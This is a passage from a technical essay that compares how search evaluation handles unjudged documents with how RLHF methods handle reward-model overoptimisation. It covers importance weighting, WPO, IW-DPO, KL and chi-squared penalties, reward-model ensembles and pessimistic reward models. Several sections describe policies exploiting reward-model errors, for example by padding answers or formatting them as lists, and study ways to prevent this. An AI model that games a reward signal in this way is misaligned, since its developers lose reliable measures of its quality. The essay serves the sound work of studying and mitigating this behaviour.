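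The run from Sabir Research shows how much the correction depends on that assumption. If Sabir's run had been left out of the AQUAINT pool, its score would have fallen to 0.202. Correcting for the average loss of 3.2% would have raised the score to only about 0.209, recovering a tenth of the loss.

Evaluators can get a safer estimate by judging the new system's results in full for a few queries. If full judging raises its mean AP on ten such queries from 0.24 to 0.28, they can add 0.04 to its score on the remaining queries. This method assumes that the bias against the new system is similar from query to query, but no longer assumes that the new system is like the old ones. It requires a small batch of new judgments on the new system's output.

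Lu, Moffat and Culpepper (2017) were still working on score adjustment in *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?*, because collections had grown while judging budgets remained limited. Measures that extend far down a ranking were the most affected, since they include more unjudged documents.

### From scoring systems to training them

Search researchers also applied the correction to training. According to the *Final Report Summary* on EELTR, a project in the EU's CORDIS research database, most methods for training search rankers try to maximise a measure such as AP on the training data. If that data was not chosen at random, the measure no longer represents performance on the whole collection. The project's remedy was to weight the data by how it had been sampled, as Aslam and colleagues had done for evaluation.

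Policy drift creates a similar mismatch for a reward model. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels, here human preference, stays the same. In July 2025, Ackermann and colleagues argued that overoptimisation is covariate shift combined with misspecification, meaning that the reward model is too simple to represent human preference exactly.

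An extreme case shows why the combination causes trouble. Suppose people prefer medium-length answers to short and long ones, but the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by some number, a. The initial policy writes short answers 50% of the time, medium ones 49% and long ones 1%. Nearly all the pairs that differ in length compare a short answer with a medium one, and the medium one usually wins. The best fit is therefore a positive a, which makes longer answers score higher.

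Training on that reward pushes the policy towards longer answers until 50% are long, 49% medium and 1% short. Most pairs that differ in length would now compare medium with long, and the best-fitting a would be negative. Collecting a million more labels on the initial policy's answers would not reveal this, because the mix of pairs would be the same. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the right answer however much data they gather.

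Given enough labels, a reward model that could score medium-length answers above both short and long ones would not need correcting. It could still go wrong if it had seen too few long answers, but reweighting cannot fix a shortage of data.

### The importance weight and its cost

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the weight is

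w = [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] × [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the initial one. The probability of the prompt and the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ do not appear, because the method assumes that neither has changed and they cancel. Averaged over the old data, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy.

In the example, long answers have become 50 times as likely, short ones one-fiftieth as likely, and medium ones are unchanged. Each medium-long pair therefore gets a weight of 50, and each short-medium pair gets 1/50. The 30,000 labelled pairs include about 294 medium-long pairs and 14,700 short-medium pairs. After weighting, the medium-long pairs count as about 14,700 and the short-medium pairs as about 294, so a becomes negative, as it should.

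However, about three of the 30,000 pairs compare two long answers, and each of these gets a weight of 50 × 50, or 2,500. Together they carry a quarter of the total weight, and one careless label among them would count as much as 2,500 ordinary labels. The weighted dataset is therefore right on average but very noisy. Its effective sample size is about 46, by the standard formula of the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

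The paper's error bound describes the same cost. It concerns the extra loss, on the current policy's outputs, of the reward model that training finds compared with the best one of its kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

extra loss ≤ 4W × ℜ + W × C × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ))

Here N is the number of labelled pairs, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. ℜ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily this kind of reward model can fit pure noise, and it shrinks as N grows. The whole bound is proportional to W. If W rises from 1 to 2,500, keeping the second term the same size would take 6.25 million times as many labels. The bound is a worst case, but it shows that we can infer little about an ordinary dataset from a guarantee that assumes unlimited data.

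The problem is worse for real responses because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes in wording habits can produce very large weights. If each token in a 50-token summary becomes 10% more likely, the summary becomes about 117 times as likely, and a pair of such summaries gets a weight of about 13,800.

### How well the corrected reward model worked

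In principle, developers should retrain the reward model after every change to the policy, but that would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues worked in stages. They trained a reward model on about 278,000 pairs from the initial policy, then trained the policy against it for 100,000 samples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Next they computed the importance weights, retrained the reward model on the same labels, and continued training the policy against the new version.

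They also changed the KL penalty at each stage to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one, because they expected the corrected reward model to be most accurate near the latest policy. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results.

On TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, a Pythia 1B policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three repetitions. The three-stage method raised this to 73.6%. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the other five combinations of model and task, although the gains on a chatbot task were only about three points. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the three-stage method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method added about a fifth to the running time and required no new labels.

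The procedure as a whole clearly helps. It changes several things at once, though, and a separate experiment with Pythia 1B tried some of them individually:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with part of its internal state reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

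Changing the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the three-stage method gained, and it involves no reweighting. A separate project, ProRL, introduced the same change at about the same time and called it "reference resets". The two-stage method scored 1.1 points higher than the KL change alone. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two-stage results in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be chance.

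Lowering β alone in ordinary PPO improved the policy, but not as much as the full method did, so a weaker KL penalty does not seem to explain the whole gain. Some of the remaining gain could come from the weights, but it could also come from retraining alone. A reward model trained afresh on the same labels will make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old model loses some of its advantage. Retraining the reward model at the same points with every weight set to 1 would help separate these two explanations, but the experiment did not include this.

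### Weights that are nearly all equal

A stronger reason to doubt that the weights had much effect is that the team raised them to the power 0.001 to control the noise, which turns a weight of 2,500 into 1.008. In the main experiments, they also replaced the denominator, π₀'s probability for a pair, with a mixture of 90% π₀ and 10% π. This capped each weight at 10 before the exponent was applied and at 1.0023 afterward.

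The weights can fall further than they can rise. If every token in a pair of 50-token summaries has become 2.5 times less likely, the pair is about 10^40 times less likely than it was at the start, and its flattened weight is about 0.91. So the reweighting might reduce the influence of the most outdated pairs by about a tenth, while hardly increasing that of any pair. The guarantee of consistency applies to the full weights, but a reward model trained with weights raised to such a small power still mostly fits the initial policy's outputs.

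If the weights were responsible for the gains, we would expect the results to change in some orderly way as the weights became stronger. The team raised the weights to powers from 0.001 to 0.03. Even the largest power reduces a weight of 2,500 to about 1.26. In order of increasing power, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. All of these beat the 64.4% for ordinary PPO, but stronger weights did not help more.

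Better evidence for the principle comes from a toy experiment that used the full weights. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a very small neural network. After retraining, the reward model was more accurate around the current policy. After three rounds, the policy was close to optimal, while ordinary PPO stalled. But the initial policy already covered most of the plane. Language has vastly more possible outputs, and an initial policy samples very few of them.

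### Reweighting without a reward model

Several teams have added weights to DPO. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make each pair's weight depend only on how likely the current policy is to write the two responses. They justify this by imagining that pairs are sampled from the current policy forever and only those the dataset has labels for are kept. Each labelled pair would then turn up in proportion to its probability under the current policy.

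Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weights leave out the division by π₀. Suppose 99% of the labelled responses are in one style and 1% in another, and the current policy uses both equally. If each style has the same number of possible responses, the current policy gives the average response in each style the same probability. WPO then weights them equally, so the first style keeps 99% of the influence, whereas true importance weights would give each style half. WPO's weights are correct only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response, and no useful language model meets that condition.

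Still, WPO has the practical advantage that it does not require the original models' probabilities for their responses, so it works on datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses came from 17 models. Zhou and colleagues averaged the log probability over a response's tokens so that long responses did not get vanishingly small weights. They also rescaled the result so that typical outputs of the current policy would all have weights near 1. Averaged over five runs, training on UltraFeedback with WPO raised a Llama-3 8B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 33.8%, compared with 28.2% for plain DPO. For a Mistral 7B model, the win rates were 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO.

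WPO's gains may not carry over to every setting. When Ackermann and colleagues tested it for comparison, it beat DPO in only three of their six combinations of model and task.

WPO seems to work mainly by concentrating on bad responses that the policy is still likely to write. When Zhou and colleagues weighted pairs by the probability of the rejected response alone, the results were about as good as when they used both responses. Weighting by the preferred response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. Labels on a policy's own outputs are valuable for a similar reason, but WPO can only select mistakes already in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues concede that WPO does not close the gap with training on fresh outputs.

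### Estimating the weight from a few new labels

*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a wider problem, in which the prompts, responses and people's preferences may all have changed. Its method, IW-DPO, uses a small set of labelled pairs from the new conditions. It weights each old pair by an estimate of how much more common such pairs are in the new data than in the old.

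Estimating importance weights for whole texts would be impractical, so the method first reduces each pair to either its DPO loss or the two rewards that DPO implicitly assigns to its responses. It then compares how these values are distributed in the old and new data, and repeats this as training proceeds. The loss-based version gives two pairs the same weight if they have the same loss, even if they are very different, so a pair that shows a new trick could be weighted like an ordinary one. The team found that the reward-based version separated useful pairs from irrelevant ones more clearly.

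Lodkaew and colleagues tested three simulated changes. In the first, the training data mixed helpful but harmful responses with helpful and harmless ones, and the goal was a model that was both helpful and harmless. The second mixed science fiction prompts with science prompts, and the third mixed American and Indian cultural preferences. IW-DPO raised win rates by about 4% overall compared with plain DPO, though by less in the cultural case. In all three, the old data already contained examples of what the new conditions required, and the method had to pick them out. They also found that results got worse as the change became more severe.

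IW-DPO resembles the safer kind of score adjustment in search evaluation. Both use a small number of new labels to learn how the old ones are misleading, so they can handle a change that nobody modelled in advance. However, the new labels cannot extend the old data to cases it doesn't cover.

### Weights that stop the training

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same weight as Ackermann and colleagues to the DPO loss, but caps it instead of raising it to the power of 0.001. DPO's loss covers only labelled pairs, so its built-in restraint on drift weakens once the policy produces other responses. In theory, weighting the responses turns that restraint back into a proper KL penalty.

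The team tested the method on the TL;DR task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model. With weak regularisation, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted method kept improving or stayed level. Capping the weights at about 2.7 worked best, giving a win rate of about 92%. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 favoured the weighted method's answers over the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO.

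This stability arose because the labelled responses became less likely under the current policy as training went on, so their weights shrank towards zero and the policy had fewer and fewer pairs to learn from. In the summarisation experiment, drift stopped at a KL divergence of about 30. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping, the practice of ending training before a model gets worse, except that no separate test set is needed to choose when to stop.

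Importance weights reduce the influence of old labels as the labels become irrelevant, which leaves the policy roughly where it is. This is a useful safeguard, but it does not make the old labels informative about the policy's new outputs, as importance weighting was supposed to do.

The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Weight given to a pair | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
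| Ackermann and colleagues | Ratio of new to old probability, raised to the power 0.001 | Probabilities under the original policy | Weights nearly all equal |
| WPO | Probability under the current policy, adjusted for length | Only the current policy | Ignores how often the data contains each kind of response |
| IW-DPO | Estimated ratio of new to old data | A small labelled set from the new conditions | Gets worse as the change becomes severe |
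| Nguyen and colleagues | Ratio of new to old probability, up to a limit | Probabilities under the original policy | Stops learning once the policy leaves the data |

### Known probabilities and real coverage

A full correction needs to know how the data was sampled. Search organisers who use inferred AP know this because they designed the sample. RLHF developers know it when a single model of their own wrote all the responses and they saved its weights and sampling settings. They do not know it for a dataset like UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 wrote some of the responses and OpenAI does not publish the model's probabilities for them. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. Later filtering and active selection also change a pair's chance of being in the dataset, so developers would need a record of those chances too.

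The correction can also only emphasise responses that the data contains. Each guarantee assumes the old data could have included anything the new policy writes, which is true of language models only in theory.

In the earlier example, an odd format goes from one answer in a thousand to half of them. A quarter of the trained policy's pairs will then compare two answers in the odd format, and each such pair in the old data should get a weight of about 250,000. But a dataset of 30,000 pairs contains 0.03 of them on average. Although their probability is not zero, about 97 such datasets in 100 have none, so there is nothing for the weight to multiply. The other three usually have one, and its label counts for eight times as much as 30,000 unweighted labels. The estimate is correct on average over all such datasets, but too inaccurate to use in any one of them.

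Replacing a tenth of the pairs with freshly labeled ones, which sharply reduced the worst-case error in the same example, also keeps every weight at or below 10. Ackermann and colleagues imposed the same limit by including a 10% share of the current policy in their formula, without adding any pairs from that policy to the dataset. This kept the weights small but gave the reward model no additional examples of the policy's new outputs.

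## The case for trusting only the judged region

Importance weights and inferred AP both use existing human labels to estimate the missing ones. Other researchers prefer to avoid such estimates. In search evaluation, they have designed measures that skip unjudged documents or show how much of a score depends on them. In RLHF, they have designed penalties that grow as the policy moves away from familiar responses.

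To see how the search measures differ, suppose a run returns five documents for a query in this order: unjudged, relevant, unjudged, nonrelevant, relevant. The assessors know of two relevant documents for this query, and the run has found both. Ordinary AP treats the unjudged documents as nonrelevant and gives (1/2 + 2/5) / 2, or 0.45.

If an assessor later finds both unjudged documents relevant, AP rises to (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/5) / 4, or 0.95. If only the first is relevant, AP is 0.87, and if only the second is, AP is 0.59. If neither is relevant, it stays at 0.45. So even if the collection has no other relevant documents, the true AP of this list could be as low as 0.45 or as high as 0.95, and the standard rule gives the lowest value.

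### Bpref

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, pointed out that AP makes no distinction between a document that assessors rejected and one they never saw. Their alternative, bpref (short for binary preference), uses judged documents only. It lowers a run's score each time a judged nonrelevant document is ranked above a relevant one:

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

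R is the number of known relevant documents. The sum is over the relevant documents that the run retrieved, and n is the number of judged nonrelevant documents ranked above each one, capped at R. In the example, the first relevant document has no judged nonrelevant document above it and contributes 1. The second has one above it and contributes 1 − 1/2. Bpref is therefore (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75.

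The score is coarse with so few relevant documents, so Buckley and Voorhees used a variant in their experiments, bpref-10, which divides n by R + 10 instead of R. This raises the example's score to 0.96. A later version of bpref divides n by the number of judged nonrelevant documents if that number is smaller than R. The change rarely matters, because assessors usually judge far more documents nonrelevant than relevant.

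Bpref treats relevance judgments as preference data. If assessors mark R documents relevant and N not relevant, they have implicitly expressed N × R preferences, or about 155,000 pairs per query for TREC-8. The usual accuracy test for a reward model works in much the same way, measuring the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Neither measure covers unlabelled items, so a run can fill its list with unjudged documents, and a reward model can give absurd scores to unlabelled responses, without changing the result.

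When all the judgments were available, bpref-10 and mean AP ranked systems similarly, with a tau between 0.89 and 0.94 on three TREC collections. Buckley and Voorhees then deleted judgments at random until only 1% were left, and bpref-10's rankings changed less than those of the standard measures. But they assumed the original judgments were fair, and random deletion kept them fair, so the experiment didn't test how bpref-10 handles biased judgments.

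### Condensed lists

In 2007 Tetsuya Sakai proposed something simpler, which was to delete the unjudged documents from a run, close the gaps and compute an ordinary measure on what remains. For AP, the result is

AP′ = (1/R) × Σ C(r′)/r′

where r′ is a relevant document's rank in the condensed list and C(r′) is the number of relevant documents down to that rank. The example condenses to relevant, nonrelevant, relevant, so AP′ is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83.

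Bpref is almost the same measure as AP′. Each term of AP′ equals 1 − n/r′, where n is again the number of judged nonrelevant documents above the relevant one and r′ is the relevant document's rank. Bpref's terms have the same form but divide n by a constant instead of the rank. Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, lecture notes for a 2013 winter school, gives the example of a query with 500 relevant and 500 nonrelevant judged documents. If a relevant document moves up from second place to first, its contribution to AP′ doubles from 0.5 to 1, but its contribution to bpref rises only from 0.998 to 1. A move from rank 100 to rank 99 raises its contribution to bpref by the same small amount. This is a weakness because most people care much more about the first result than the ninety-ninth.

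### Rank-biased precision and its residual

Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel's rank-biased precision (RBP), from 2008, puts a number on what the judgments leave unknown. It imagines a reader who looks at the first result and then moves from each result to the next with a fixed probability p, called persistence. The score is

RBP = (1 − p) × Σ g(r) × p^(r−1)

where g(r) is 1 if the document at rank r is relevant and 0 if it is not. With p at 0.8, the reader looks at five documents on average. The first rank has a weight of 0.2, the second 0.16, the third 0.128 and so on, and the weights of an endless list add up to 1.

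In the example, the relevant documents at ranks 2 and 5 contribute 0.16 and 0.082, so RBP is 0.24. The unjudged documents at ranks 1 and 3 could add up to 0.328. Documents below rank 5 could add up to another 0.8^5, also about 0.328. The total of these unknown weights, 0.66, is called the residual. The true score lies between 0.24 and 0.90, and it can't reach 1 because the assessors rejected the document at rank 4.

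| Measure | Score for the example list | Treatment of the unjudged documents |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.45 | Counts them as not relevant |
| Bpref, 2004 formula | 0.75 | Ignores them |
| Condensed AP | 0.83 | Removes them |
| RBP, persistence 0.8 | 0.24, with up to 0.66 more | Reports the weight they carry |

AP has no equally simple residual, because a newly found relevant document can lower the AP of a run that missed it. Such a document can only raise RBP or leave it unchanged, because the RBP formula does not include the total number of relevant documents. The residual also shows which documents are most worth judging. In the example, judging the documents at ranks 1 and 3 would halve the uncertainty, mostly because of the document at rank 1.

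Evaluators often drop the residual when they average RBP over many queries. Park's *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* works out the uncertainty in such an average, assuming every unjudged document has the same probability of being relevant. If that probability is one half and the documents are independent, the example's expected score is 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Over 50 queries with lists like this one, the standard deviation of the mean falls to about 0.02, but the guaranteed range is still 0.24 to 0.90.

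The narrow range is justified only if the errors are independent. If the unjudged documents are all of one type that the pool missed, as in AQUAINT, they may nearly all be relevant, and averaging over more queries will not help. Significance tests don't reveal this problem. In experiments with pools of different depths, p-values were only weakly related to the size of the residual.

### When judgments are missing at random

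Sakai and Kando (2007), in *A Further Note on Alternatives to Bpref*, compared these measures on two TREC and two NTCIR collections. They deleted judgments at random and counted how many pairs of systems still showed a statistically significant difference under each measure. For the TREC 2003 Robust track, they took one run from each of 16 teams, which gives 120 pairs.

| Measure | Pairs separated with all judgments | With 10% of judgments |
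|---|---|---|
| Condensed AP | 77 | 63 |
| Bpref | 69 | 47 |
| AP | 77 | 13 |
| RBP, persistence 0.95 | 55 | 26 |
| RBP, persistence 0.8 | 57 | 6 |

AP did badly because deleting judgments at random adds a lot of noise. Suppose a query has ten relevant documents and a run ranks them in the first ten places. If only one of the ten judgments is left, AP can range from 0.1 to 1, depending on the rank of that document, and averages 0.29. Condensed AP is always 1, because it removes the other nine documents, which are now unjudged, from the list.

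A measure that finds more significant differences isn't better if the differences are wrong. On the NTCIR collection of Chinese documents, bpref found 39 significant differences with a tenth of the judgments, but 10 of them did not appear with all the judgments.

RBP performs poorly because it doesn't account for the total number of relevant documents. With a persistence of 0.95, a perfect ranking scores only 0.40 if a query has ten relevant documents but 0.99 if it has a hundred, so queries with many relevant documents dominate the average. RBP is useful for measuring how much is unknown about a score, but less useful for deciding which system is better.

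### When judgments are missing for a reason

Real pools lack judgments for the documents that no contributing run ranked highly, so the missing judgments are not a random sample. In *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, Sakai (2009) therefore tested nine measures after removing whole systems from the pool or reducing its depth. Measures computed on condensed lists were then no longer reliably better than their ordinary versions, though condensed AP still generally beat bpref and RBP.

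An experiment Sakai published in 2008 partly explains this. Ordinary measures tended to underrate systems that had not contributed to the pool, while condensed lists tended to overrate them. A new system returns many unjudged documents, and removing them to condense the list moves its relevant documents up.

The error can be very large in a single list. Suppose two systems each return the only two known relevant documents at ranks 4 and 8, along with six useless ones. One system contributed to the pool, so assessors have already rejected its six useless documents. The other is new, and nobody has judged its six. Ordinary AP gives both systems 0.25, which is correct. Condensed AP gives the old system 0.25 and the new one 1.

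Whether it is better to remove unjudged documents or to count them as nonrelevant depends on how many are relevant. In the 2022 re-judging of TREC-8, assessors found 4% of the new documents relevant. If each unjudged document in the five-document example has a 4% chance of being relevant, the example's expected true AP is 0.47. The ordinary score is then 0.02 too low and the condensed score 0.36 too high. The condensed score is closer to the expected true AP only when the chance of relevance exceeds about a third. Random deletion can easily raise the chance that high, because it removes judgments from documents at the top of good runs, where relevant documents are common.

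Some shallow collections come closer to that situation than TREC-8 does. In a 2012 test on a Chinese web collection with a pool depth of 20, comparisons between new systems and the pool's contributors were more reliable with condensed lists than with ordinary measures. Condensed lists could still fail when the new systems were not competitive.

An evaluator who isn't sure which case applies can report both scores. The two scores tend to err in opposite directions for a new system, so a large gap between them suggests that the collection isn't enough to determine which system is better.

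### The counterparts in RLHF

RLHF has a counterpart to each of these measures:

| RLHF method | Closest search measure | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy on labelled pairs; the DPO loss | Bpref and condensed lists | Unlabelled items have no direct effect | Training can move probability to the unlabelled items |
| KL penalty | Counting unjudged documents as nonrelevant | Unfamiliar output loses credit, whatever its quality | The charge grows slowly and can be outweighed |
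| Chi-squared penalty | The same rule | The same | The charge grows much faster for rare output |
| Worst score in an ensemble | The lower end of RBP's range | Scores output by a low estimate | Nothing guarantees that the truth is higher |
| Reward model that also estimates its uncertainty | RBP with its residual | Reports a score and how much is unknown | The uncertainty is itself a prediction |

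DPO shows why ignoring unlabelled items in training is dangerous. In the toy case from *The Importance of Online Data*, the policy gave 39% of its probability to a response that nobody had judged, and the loss did not reflect this. A condensed list has the same problem. A developer who used condensed AP to tune the run in the five-document example could raise the score from 0.83 to 1 by replacing the nonrelevant document at rank 4 with any unjudged one, even if the replacement was also nonrelevant. Ordinary AP would stay at 0.45.

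### The KL penalty as a safeguard

The KL penalty lowers the reward of a response according to how much likelier it has become since training began. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the resulting policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

With this safeguard, a response that the initial policy would almost never write needs a very high reward to become common. But the formula puts the reward in an exponent, so a moderate error in the reward can be enough to make a rare response common. Suppose the initial policy uses an odd format in one of every thousand answers, and the reward model overrates that format by one point. With β at 0.1, that extra point multiplies the format's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy then uses it 96% of the time.

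Counting unjudged documents as nonrelevant is stricter than using a KL penalty in RLHF. A search system gets no credit for an unjudged document, however high it scores the document's relevance. But a sufficiently high reward can outweigh the KL penalty, even if no labels support that reward.

The penalty also applies equally to changes people have labelled and changes they have not. If labellers have compared thousands of long answers with short ones, the reward model may be quite accurate about when long answers are better, but the policy still loses reward for writing more of them.

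A further mismatch arises when the labelled responses come from other models. In HelpSteer3-Preference, none of the 17 models that supplied responses was a Llama model. A KL penalty measured from an initial Llama policy would limit how much training changed the policy, but would keep it near Llama's own way of writing, which nobody had labelled, rather than near the responses people had judged.

### The chi-squared penalty

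In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation and propose adding a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over the initial policy's responses, where r is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial one. Some definitions halve this average.

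If the labelled responses came from the initial policy, the chi-squared divergence equals C² − 1, where C is the factor in Tang, Chen and He's bound on a reward model's error, so it measures the loss of coverage directly. When long answers went from 10% to 90% of responses, the KL divergence was 1.76 and the chi-squared divergence was 7.1. If an odd format goes from one answer in a thousand to half of them, the KL divergence is only 2.76, but the chi-squared divergence is 249.

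Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties with a small change to DPO. They replace DPO's implicit reward, β × log z, with β × (z + log z), where z is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The difference is modest when z is near 1. When z is 100, log z is 4.6 and z + log z is 104.6, so a response needs a far higher reward to become a hundred times more common.

The table shows how much difference this makes. In each row, the reward model scores one style one point higher than everything else, β is 0.1, and training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty.

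| Style's share in the initial policy | Final share, KL penalty | Final share, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 1% | over 99% | 8.7% |
| 10% | over 99% | 72% |

A dataset of 30,000 pairs from the initial policy would contain about 60 responses in the rarest of these styles, 600 in the next and 6,000 in the most common. The combined penalty therefore lets a style spread roughly in line with the number of labelled examples supporting its score. The KL penalty hardly distinguishes between the three styles at this setting.

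The theory behind the method also requires less of the data than DPO does. With the combined penalty, the trained policy should do nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data covers well. The guarantee does not extend to better policies outside the region the data covers well, and a method that stays inside that region is unlikely to find them.

The chi-squared penalty still depends on how common a response was, not on whether the reward model scores it correctly. Sixty examples may be enough to learn that people dislike a certain format but far too few to judge the medical advice written in it.

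### Ensembles scored by their worst member

Developers can use disagreement between reward models to decide which pairs to label and when to lower a response's score during training.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried two cautious ways of combining their scores. One uses the lowest score. The other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance.

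Suppose five reward models give a familiar response 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.8, and an unfamiliar one 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 3.8 and 2.9. The unfamiliar response has a higher average, 2.94 to 1.96, but its lowest score is 0.5, compared with 1.8 for the familiar one. It also ranks lower if the variance is subtracted from the average, 1.31 to 1.95. Because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, developers have to give the models a common zero before comparing their scores. Otherwise, one model could give the lowest score to every response because its scale starts lower.

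In experiments with a gold reward model, the cautious methods almost eliminated overoptimisation when the policy generated several responses and only the best was kept, and they improved performance by up to 70%. This held even with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed. With PPO, the methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

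The lower end of RBP's range is a certain bound, given the judgments, because it counts every unjudged document as irrelevant. The lowest score in an ensemble of five reward models is only an estimate, and it can be too high. If all five models score long answers too highly, a padded response could get 3.9, 3.7, 4.1, 3.8 and 3.6, and even the 3.6 would easily beat the familiar response.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with about equal accuracy on ordinary test data gave very different scores once a policy had changed, so ensembles caught some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But policies could exploit even the more varied ensembles, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. On a helpfulness task, for example, policies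 learned to write more of their answers as lists.

Adding more members to the ensemble would not expose a mistake they all share, just as averaging RBP over more queries does not help when all the unjudged documents are of the same kind. Developers need a member that learned from different data or works differently, or a person who looks at the responses.

Wolf and colleagues collected labels on the policy's new outputs in each round. This addresses the shared gaps directly, which an ensemble trained on old labels can't do.

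### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Training and running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so some recent methods use a single model to produce both a score and a measure of its uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over rewards, learned from ordinary preference labels. During reinforcement learning, the method penalizes responses with uncertain rewards. In the paper's experiments, this delayed when the policy began to exploit the reward model.

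A reward model that reports its uncertainty resembles rank-biased precision (RBP) with its residual, but the model's uncertainty comes from the same training data as its score. RBP's formula sets the weight of each unjudged document. A reward model has to detect that a response is unfamiliar, and it may fail to do so for the same reason that it scores the response wrongly.

A wide distribution can also reflect disagreement between people rather than a lack of examples, as on the close pairs in the *Llama 2* project. Penalising uncertainty keeps the policy near labelled responses when the uncertainty comes from a lack of examples, but when it comes from disagreement, the penalty pushes the policy away from matters of taste, which could make its writing blander without making it any safer.

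*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low scores to the responses that a policy would otherwise exploit, as far as the labelled preferences allow. This comes closer to RBP's lower bound than an ensemble does, because it searches for a low score consistent with the labels, while an ensemble relies on one of its five models happening to give one.

With this reward model, the team could train a summarisation policy without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from the responses in the dataset and still performed well. This is evidence against treating KL divergence as a measure of danger, because a policy can move a long way safely if the reward model scores the right responses conservatively. But the result comes from TL;DR, where a good summary has to stay close to the post it summarises. Open-ended requests allow many more kinds of response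 that the labels don't cover.

### What caution costs

Search evaluators have for decades counted unjudged documents as nonrelevant, which is a pessimistic rule. It prevents a system from gaining anything by returning documents that nobody has checked, but it also means that some real improvements go unnoticed. The Sabir run's unusual finds would have gone unnoticed if the run had not contributed to the AQUAINT pool.

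The rule also has a natural floor, because a search result can't be worse than useless under AP. Rewards have no such floor, so a developer who wants to treat unlabelled responses pessimistically has to decide how bad to assume they are. Giving them the average reward of the initial policy's responses would discourage the policy from seeking them out, while giving them the reward of the worst labelled response would make it avoid them almost entirely.

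This choice matters more in RLHF because developers want the policy to become better than the models that supplied the data. A rule that gave no credit to models whose responses were not labelled would have prevented the large gain Llama made by training on HelpSteer3-Preference. Ackermann and colleagues got most of their improvement by measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, which let the policy move further from its starting point.

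Pessimism can lead to choosing the response that is probably worse, even when the uncertainty estimates are perfect. Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score ranks the first higher, by 1.8 to 1.6. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the second response is better 72% of the time. For a single choice between two random responses, the unadjusted score is the better guide.

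The argument for caution is stronger in training because the policy makes many such choices and tends to settle on responses that the reward model overrates. High scores are right less often among those responses than in general, so the calculation above would use the wrong probability. A penalty for uncertainty would partly correct this.

In the odd-format example, the combined chi-squared penalty limits the format's spread to 0.9% of answers. That avoids nearly all the damage if the format's extra point is an error, but it gives up nearly all the benefit if the format really is one point better. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 would let the format reach only 9.6%, while a style that started at 1% could reach 93%. The penalty treats a real improvement and an error the same way at any setting, because the formula contains only the reward model's score and the two probabilities.

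Developers can check whether the reward model is right about a new style by having people judge some examples. If people compare 100 answers in the new style with ordinary answers to the same prompts, developers can estimate how often the new style wins to within about ten percentage points. If adopting the style would gain one point when the reward model is right and lose one when it is wrong, developers should let the style spread if they think the model is more likely right than wrong. If a mistake would lose three points instead, they should require at least a 75% chance that the model is right. A pessimistic reward can hold the policy back while they collect these labels, and they can relax it for the kinds of response that people turn out to prefer.

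## The case for letting a model supply the missing labels

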